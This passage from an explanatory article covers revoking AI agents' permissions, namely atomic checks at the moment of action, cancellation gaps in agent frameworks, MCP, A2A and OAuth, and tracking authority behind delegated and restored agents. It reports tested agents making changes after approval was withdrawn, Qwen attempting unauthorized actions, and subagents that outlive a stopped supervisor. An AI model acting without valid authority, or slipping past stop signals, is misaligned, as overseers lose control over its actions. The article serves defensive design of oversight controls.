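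Common benchmarks don't measure whether an agent checks its permission at the moment it acts. τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, scores a task by comparing the final database with the correct one. Santos-Grueiro took three of its tasks, in which the agent changes an address, arranges a return or cancels an order, and revoked the permission just before the agent's first change. Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 made the change in all 12 of their runs, and the official scorer gave every run full credit. The revocation came so late that the agents could hardly have known about it, but agents that knew and went ahead anyway would have received the same scores. When a status lookup revealed the revocation, none of these four models made the change.

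An agent's own action can also end its permission. In a test with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, all five models sent two changes to a ticket in one message, both approved for version 7 of the ticket. The first change created version 8, so the approval no longer covered the second, but LangChain applied both. With CommitGate added, the ticket service refused the second change in all five cases. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma then read the ticket again and made the change under a new approval.

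### Which checks stop the action

Santos-Grueiro compared several safeguards on a ticket whose contents stayed the same while its approval changed. The agent had already prepared its request, and each combination below had the same outcome in all 15 runs:

| Safeguard | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change goes through | Change goes through |
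| Ticket version checked as part of the write | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| Approval and ticket checked just before the write | Change refused | Change goes through |
| CommitGate, with permission used up as part of the write | Change refused | Change refused |

The second safeguard is atomic but checks the wrong fact, and the third checks the right facts too early. All four allowed the change both when the approval was still valid and when a new approval had replaced a withdrawn one.

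*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports the same contrast for agents recovering from errors. In 112 scripted operations, the permission was no longer valid, for example because it had expired or its scope had changed. Checking again at each sensitive operation stopped all 112, while relying on the original approval stopped none. Legitimate recovery still succeeded in all 32 test cases, half of which first needed fresh evidence.

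These perfect scores are mainly evidence that the software works as designed. In Santos-Grueiro's main study, for example, the protected service and the program that labelled its actions applied the same rule, so the program could not have labelled any of the service's changes as unauthorized. The results on how agents behave are more informative, but each task ran only once per condition.

### Delay, bypasses and missing premises

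CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds, while a model may take several seconds to choose each action. Refusals can cause longer delays. When 16 workers each tried to change the same ticket at once, one succeeded and the other 15 failed because the first change had made their approvals out of date. Each of those workers would need a new approval, which could take hours if a person has to give it.

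A harder problem arises when one service holds the approval and another holds the data, since the second can't lock the first. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a reservation that covers one exact action, works once and soon expires. The ticket service uses it up in the same step as the change. Like a lease, the reservation can remain usable after the manager withdraws the original approval. If it lasts for time τ and each service's clock is accurate to within ε, the action can happen at most

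τ + 2ε

after the reservation was issued. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to 5 milliseconds, that is 1.01 seconds. Very short reservations can expire before the agent uses them. In a test with 16 workers changing different tickets across two machines, about 97% finished within a 100-millisecond limit, and practically all did with 300 milliseconds.

The check also has to be in the system that carries out the action. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion request straight to the hosting company, so a check in PocketOS's own publishing software would not have stopped it.

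Even an atomic check can test only the premises that somebody has listed. In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) built a similar system and tested it on 4,403 actions that had become invalid after approval. Checking only at the time of approval let all of them through, while Shu's final check stopped every one and still allowed all 5,899 valid actions. But on 2,560 attacks from another research group's test suite, the final check let 25% of the invalid actions through. That suite included conditions that Shu's system didn't represent, such as where data had come from.

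For server B, the scheduling software could confirm at the moment of the wipe that no job was running and that the manager's approval was still in force. If another team had left files on the disk after its last job finished, the software would still erase them unless somebody had told it to check for stored files.

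## Withdrawing permission from delegated and queued work

Suppose server B stays idle and the manager withdraws the approval on day 7. By then, the agent may have started a subagent for the wipe, obtained a separate password for it, reserved the server and queued the command to run at 2 a.m. on day 9. If the manager shuts the agent down, all of these remain, and the queued command can wipe the server even if no agent is running.

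*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses the term "carrier" for anything that can keep, pass on or use a permission after the original program has stopped, including timers, saved retries and jobs that an outside company has already accepted. Checking permission at the moment of a wipe, for example, helps only if the system carrying it out has learned that the permission was withdrawn.

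### Actions that finish after a stop

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes subagents that keep running unseen after someone terminates their supervisor. It recommends that a stop signal to the supervisor also reach its subagents. But even on a single machine, a stop signal may not prevent the next action.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks: the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used small scripted jobs with no language model. In at least one setup of each framework, one of a run's actions took effect after the framework had reported the run cancelled.

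Whether cancelled work stopped depended on details that a user would rarely see. In LangGraph's Python version, a tool stopped cleanly if Python could interrupt it, but finished its work if it ran on a separate thread. Khan found a similar difference in Temporal, a system for running long jobs that must survive crashes. A task that regularly reported its progress received the cancellation and stopped, while an otherwise identical task that sent no reports completed its action.

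Refusing a request for approval can also come too late. Five of the frameworks can ask a person to approve an action before it runs, but the request pauses only its own branch of the work, so other actions in the same step can run while the person is deciding. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the request ran while it was pending, and none of the 694 later actions did.

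These tests don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice. On ordinary customer service tasks, models mostly made their changes one at a time, which avoids the problem. Khan's repair is a separate program that every action must pass through before it affects anything outside. It blocked all the measured failures, but like any such program, it can't stop an action that bypasses it.

### What each stop signal proves

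The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool accept a long job, reply with a task number and finish later. MCP's *Tasks* requires a service that receives a cancellation to acknowledge it, but the service "is not obligated to actually stop the work". After the acknowledgement, the task may still show as working, and it may end as completed. The program that requested the cancellation may delete its own records of the task immediately, in which case it might never record how the task ended.

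The rules for ordinary MCP requests are a little stricter. The service should stop when a request is cancelled, though it may ignore the cancellation if the work is finished or can't be cancelled. The Model Context Protocol also advises the sender to ignore any response that arrives after a cancellation, even though that response might be the only sign that the action took place. The July 2026 release, Model Context Protocol (2026), tells programs to cancel a request and stop waiting when it times out. An agent shouldn't treat a timeout as proof of failure and repeat the request, since it might perform the action twice.

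Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for handing tasks to other agents. According to *Airlock* (2026), an A2A agent tries to cancel a task when asked, "but success is not guaranteed", and the standard has no command to cancel all tasks at once. Google Cloud's *Method* says to expect no more updates on a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation. The absence of updates doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

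A revoked credential may keep working for a while. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, gives programs tokens that work somewhat like temporary passwords. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, require the issuer to invalidate a revoked token immediately, but warn that the change may reach some of its servers later than others. Some services can also check a token without contacting the issuer, and they may accept a revoked token until it expires unless they have a separate arrangement with the issuer for sharing revocations.

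The issuer reports success both when it has revoked a token and when it doesn't recognise the token, so a shutdown script with a mistyped token would get the same reply as one that worked. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* describes how a program can use one token to obtain another. Whether revoking one token also ends related ones depends partly on the issuer's policy.

| Signal | What it proves | What may still happen |
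|---|---|---|
| Cancellation reply | The service received the request and may have tried to stop | The job or its subtasks finish |
| Process exit | One program has stopped | Queues, timers and remote workers continue |
| Token revocation | The issuer has invalidated one token | Other tokens still work, and services carry out jobs they already accepted |

A cancelled subtask also isn't finished, so *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) doesn't count cancellation as evidence of completion. If somebody cancels the backup of server B, a program that only checks for open subtasks might treat the backup as done and allow the wipe.

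### One worker under two authorities

Suppose the company has a single worker program that erases disks. It wipes servers for the migration under the manager's authority, A, and wipes returned laptops for the security team under a separate authority, B. On day 7 the manager withdraws A.

Stopping the worker leaves the laptops unerased even though nobody has withdrawn B. If the worker keeps running, it may still carry out the queued server wipe, because B allows it to erase disks and a service that checks only for that permission will accept the job. Work that began under A would then continue under B, though the security team never agreed to that.

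Zhu and Wang's solution is to track the authority behind each job instead of each worker. For every job, the system records the smallest sets of authorities that would be enough to permit it, much as de Kleer's truth maintenance system does for beliefs. It also records which set the job is actually using:

| Job | Sets that would be enough | Set in use | After the manager withdraws A |
|---|---|---|---|
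| Wipe the old server | {A} | {A} | Must not run |
| Erase returned laptops | {B} | {B} | Continues |
| Erase a broken backup disk | {A} or {B} | {A} | Continues only after a switch to {B} |
| Erase a disk that both teams use | {A, B} | {A, B} | Must not run |

In the third row, de Kleer's system would keep the conclusion automatically because {B} still supports it. Zhu and Wang instead require a new decision that this exact job may continue under B, with no wider effects than before. The system records the decision and switches the job to B in one indivisible step, which prevents anyone from keeping a job running just by changing its label.

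### Withdrawing one authority everywhere

Zhu and Wang's protocol, from September 2026, aims to establish that a withdrawn authority can't cause any new protected action. For authority A, it works in this order:

1. A central record permanently retires the current version of A. From then on, nobody can use that version to issue passwords, start subagents or widen permissions. Jobs and passwords that already exist are unaffected.
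2. Each service that can carry out a protected action reads the record and starts refusing anything that depends on the retired version. Some services do this later than others, so a job can still get through after step 1. The service has to account for each such job with a signed receipt.
3. The system accounts for work in transit. Each message between services has its own number, and the system must establish that a known worker accepted it, a service refused it or it expired. Otherwise, two services could each truthfully report having no work while a message was on its way from one to the other.
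4. A separate program examines the evidence and reports one of three results.

It reports "stopped" only if every listed service has supplied complete evidence. It reports "not stopped" if it has proof of a remaining job, even when other evidence is missing. Otherwise it reports "cannot tell", and only new evidence, not the passage of time, can change that to "stopped".

On day 8 in the example, the queue may still contain the server wipe, but the service that erases disks will refuse it. Once the system has accounted for everything else under A, it can report "stopped" while the worker continues erasing laptops under B.

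### What the seventeen tests show

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with 17 prepared cases, and all had the expected outcome. The most informative ones compared different ways of stopping the same job. The worker confirmed that it had scheduled the job, then acknowledged a cancellation but submitted the job anyway.

The service accepted the late job in both tests with only a cancellation, and in the one test where the authority was retired centrally. When the service had also installed its own block, it refused the job in both tests. It refused the job again after a restart, and when a second program had loaded its data before the withdrawal. The job and its timing were the same, so the block caused the refusals.

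Other cases checked that missing evidence led to "cannot tell" and that a job with two possible authorities could continue under the second. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

The suite is good evidence that the program follows its rules in the cases its developers thought of, but much weaker evidence about real shutdowns. The tests ran without any outside services, and the "protected actions" were harmless entries in a file. The 17 cases also weren't a random sample of shutdowns, and even if they had been, 17 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%, at 95% confidence.

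Zhu and Wang also prove that the protocol never wrongly reports "stopped" if several assumptions hold. One is that somebody has listed every service and every route by which A could cause a protected action. This is the qualification problem again, and a forgotten timer at an outside company would violate the assumption.

### Why current permissions aren't enough

To work out which jobs survive a withdrawal, the system has to know how each permission came about. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a list of current permissions can't provide this information.

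In the paper's main example, an organisation lets agent 1 export data, and agent 1 passes the permission on to agent 2. In a second version, the organisation has also given agent 2 the permission directly. Both agents may export data in either version. If the organisation then revokes agent 1's permission, agent 2 loses its permission in the first version but keeps it in the second. An agent that had stored only "agent 2 may export data" couldn't tell which version it was in.

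The system therefore has to keep enough history to recover who directly granted each permission to whom, when each grant is valid, and which earlier grant it depends on. It doesn't need to keep the original messages.

Choi and colleagues also calculated how much information current permissions leave out. Suppose N agents form a chain, in which the organisation authorises the first agent, the first authorises the second, and so on. Any agent may also have received the permission directly from someone further up the chain. There are

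N(N − 1)/2

possible extra grants of this kind. None of them changes who has the permission now, but each can decide who keeps it after a later revocation. With two agents there is one possible extra grant, as in the example. With ten agents there are 45, which makes 2⁴⁵ combinations, or about 35 trillion. All of them look the same in a list of current permissions.

This information takes up less than six bytes, since it consists of 45 yes-or-no facts. A full record for ten agents, including grants that go back up the chain, needs only 100. Letting each agent receive the permission from only one source would shrink the record further, but then no agent could have a backup grant when the first one ends.

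### How models handled revocation

Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of histories like the two in the example. Both histories in a pair had the same current permissions, later revocation and final question, but opposite correct answers. A model got credit only if it answered both correctly, so a model that always answered "allow" or always answered "deny" would score zero.

GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right when it had the full history and none when it had a summary of at most 256 tokens. The two summaries in each pair were identical, so the second result doesn't measure the model's reasoning. It does show that compaction can leave out a grant, which no later reasoning can recover from the summary.

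Four open-weight models (Qwen3.6, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and Mistral Small 4) also did badly with short summaries, getting 0 to 2 of 16 pairs right. They got 15 or 16 right when a trusted service also supplied the current decision.

In a harder test, Qwen and Gemma had to maintain their own record as events arrived. They read eight events at a time, and could carry forward only what they had written, up to 1,024 tokens. Choi and colleagues compared this with giving the same models better information before the final revocation:

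| Information available | Qwen, pairs correct | Gemma, pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| An exact record of the grants | 94 of 96 | 88 of 96 |
| The full history | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| The model's own record | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |

The exact record would have fitted within the limit every time, so lack of space doesn't explain the gap. The models made record-keeping mistakes, such as retaining a grant without the earlier grant it depended on. They also misread good records. In the tests with expiring permissions, Gemma's record passed the researchers' checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

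These tests are fairly small and use artificial histories, and current frontier models may keep better records. But ordinary software can store the grants exactly and decide whether an action is authorized, so there is little reason to leave this to a model. It can also enforce that decision. Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in each of two sets of 128 runs. All eight took effect when the authorization decision was only advice, and none did when software enforced it. Enforcement didn't make Qwen's own decisions more accurate.

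### Agents that come back later

An agent that is asleep or offline when the manager withdraws its permission will still have the old approval in memory when it wakes, and so will a copy restored from a backup made on day 6. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that replace or copy themselves. Whenever an agent attempts a protected action, trusted software checks whether anyone has revoked the authority of any agent it descends from. The withdrawal therefore takes effect once it reaches the software that controls the agent's actions, even if the agent is still offline.

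Under the same proposal, a restored agent counts as a new agent and needs a new authorization, even if its code is identical to the earlier version's. It doesn't get back any budget the earlier version spent. Copies have to share the remaining budget, because otherwise an agent with permission to spend $100 could make two copies of itself that could each spend $100.

### What nobody can call back

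Withdrawing permission prevents later actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. If the service accepted the wipe before installing its block, Zhu and Wang's protocol can report "stopped" even though the data is gone, once it has a receipt for the wipe and evidence that nothing further can follow from it. An agent also can't unread a confidential file or take back an email that somebody has already opened.

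Zhu and Wang prove that if an outside service can neither list its remaining work nor reliably block it, it is not always possible to determine from the other evidence whether the work has stopped. The right answer is then "cannot tell", even if the service has acknowledged the cancellation.

A company can avoid some of these cases by choosing carefully where its agents send work. It could keep irreversible jobs in its own queue, or send them only to outside services that let jobs expire or can confirm that a job will never run. Short-lived tokens also help, although they don't stop a job that a service has already accepted. If the service holding the 2 a.m. wipe can't confirm that it won't run, the manager can still protect the data by copying it elsewhere or disconnecting server B's disk before then.
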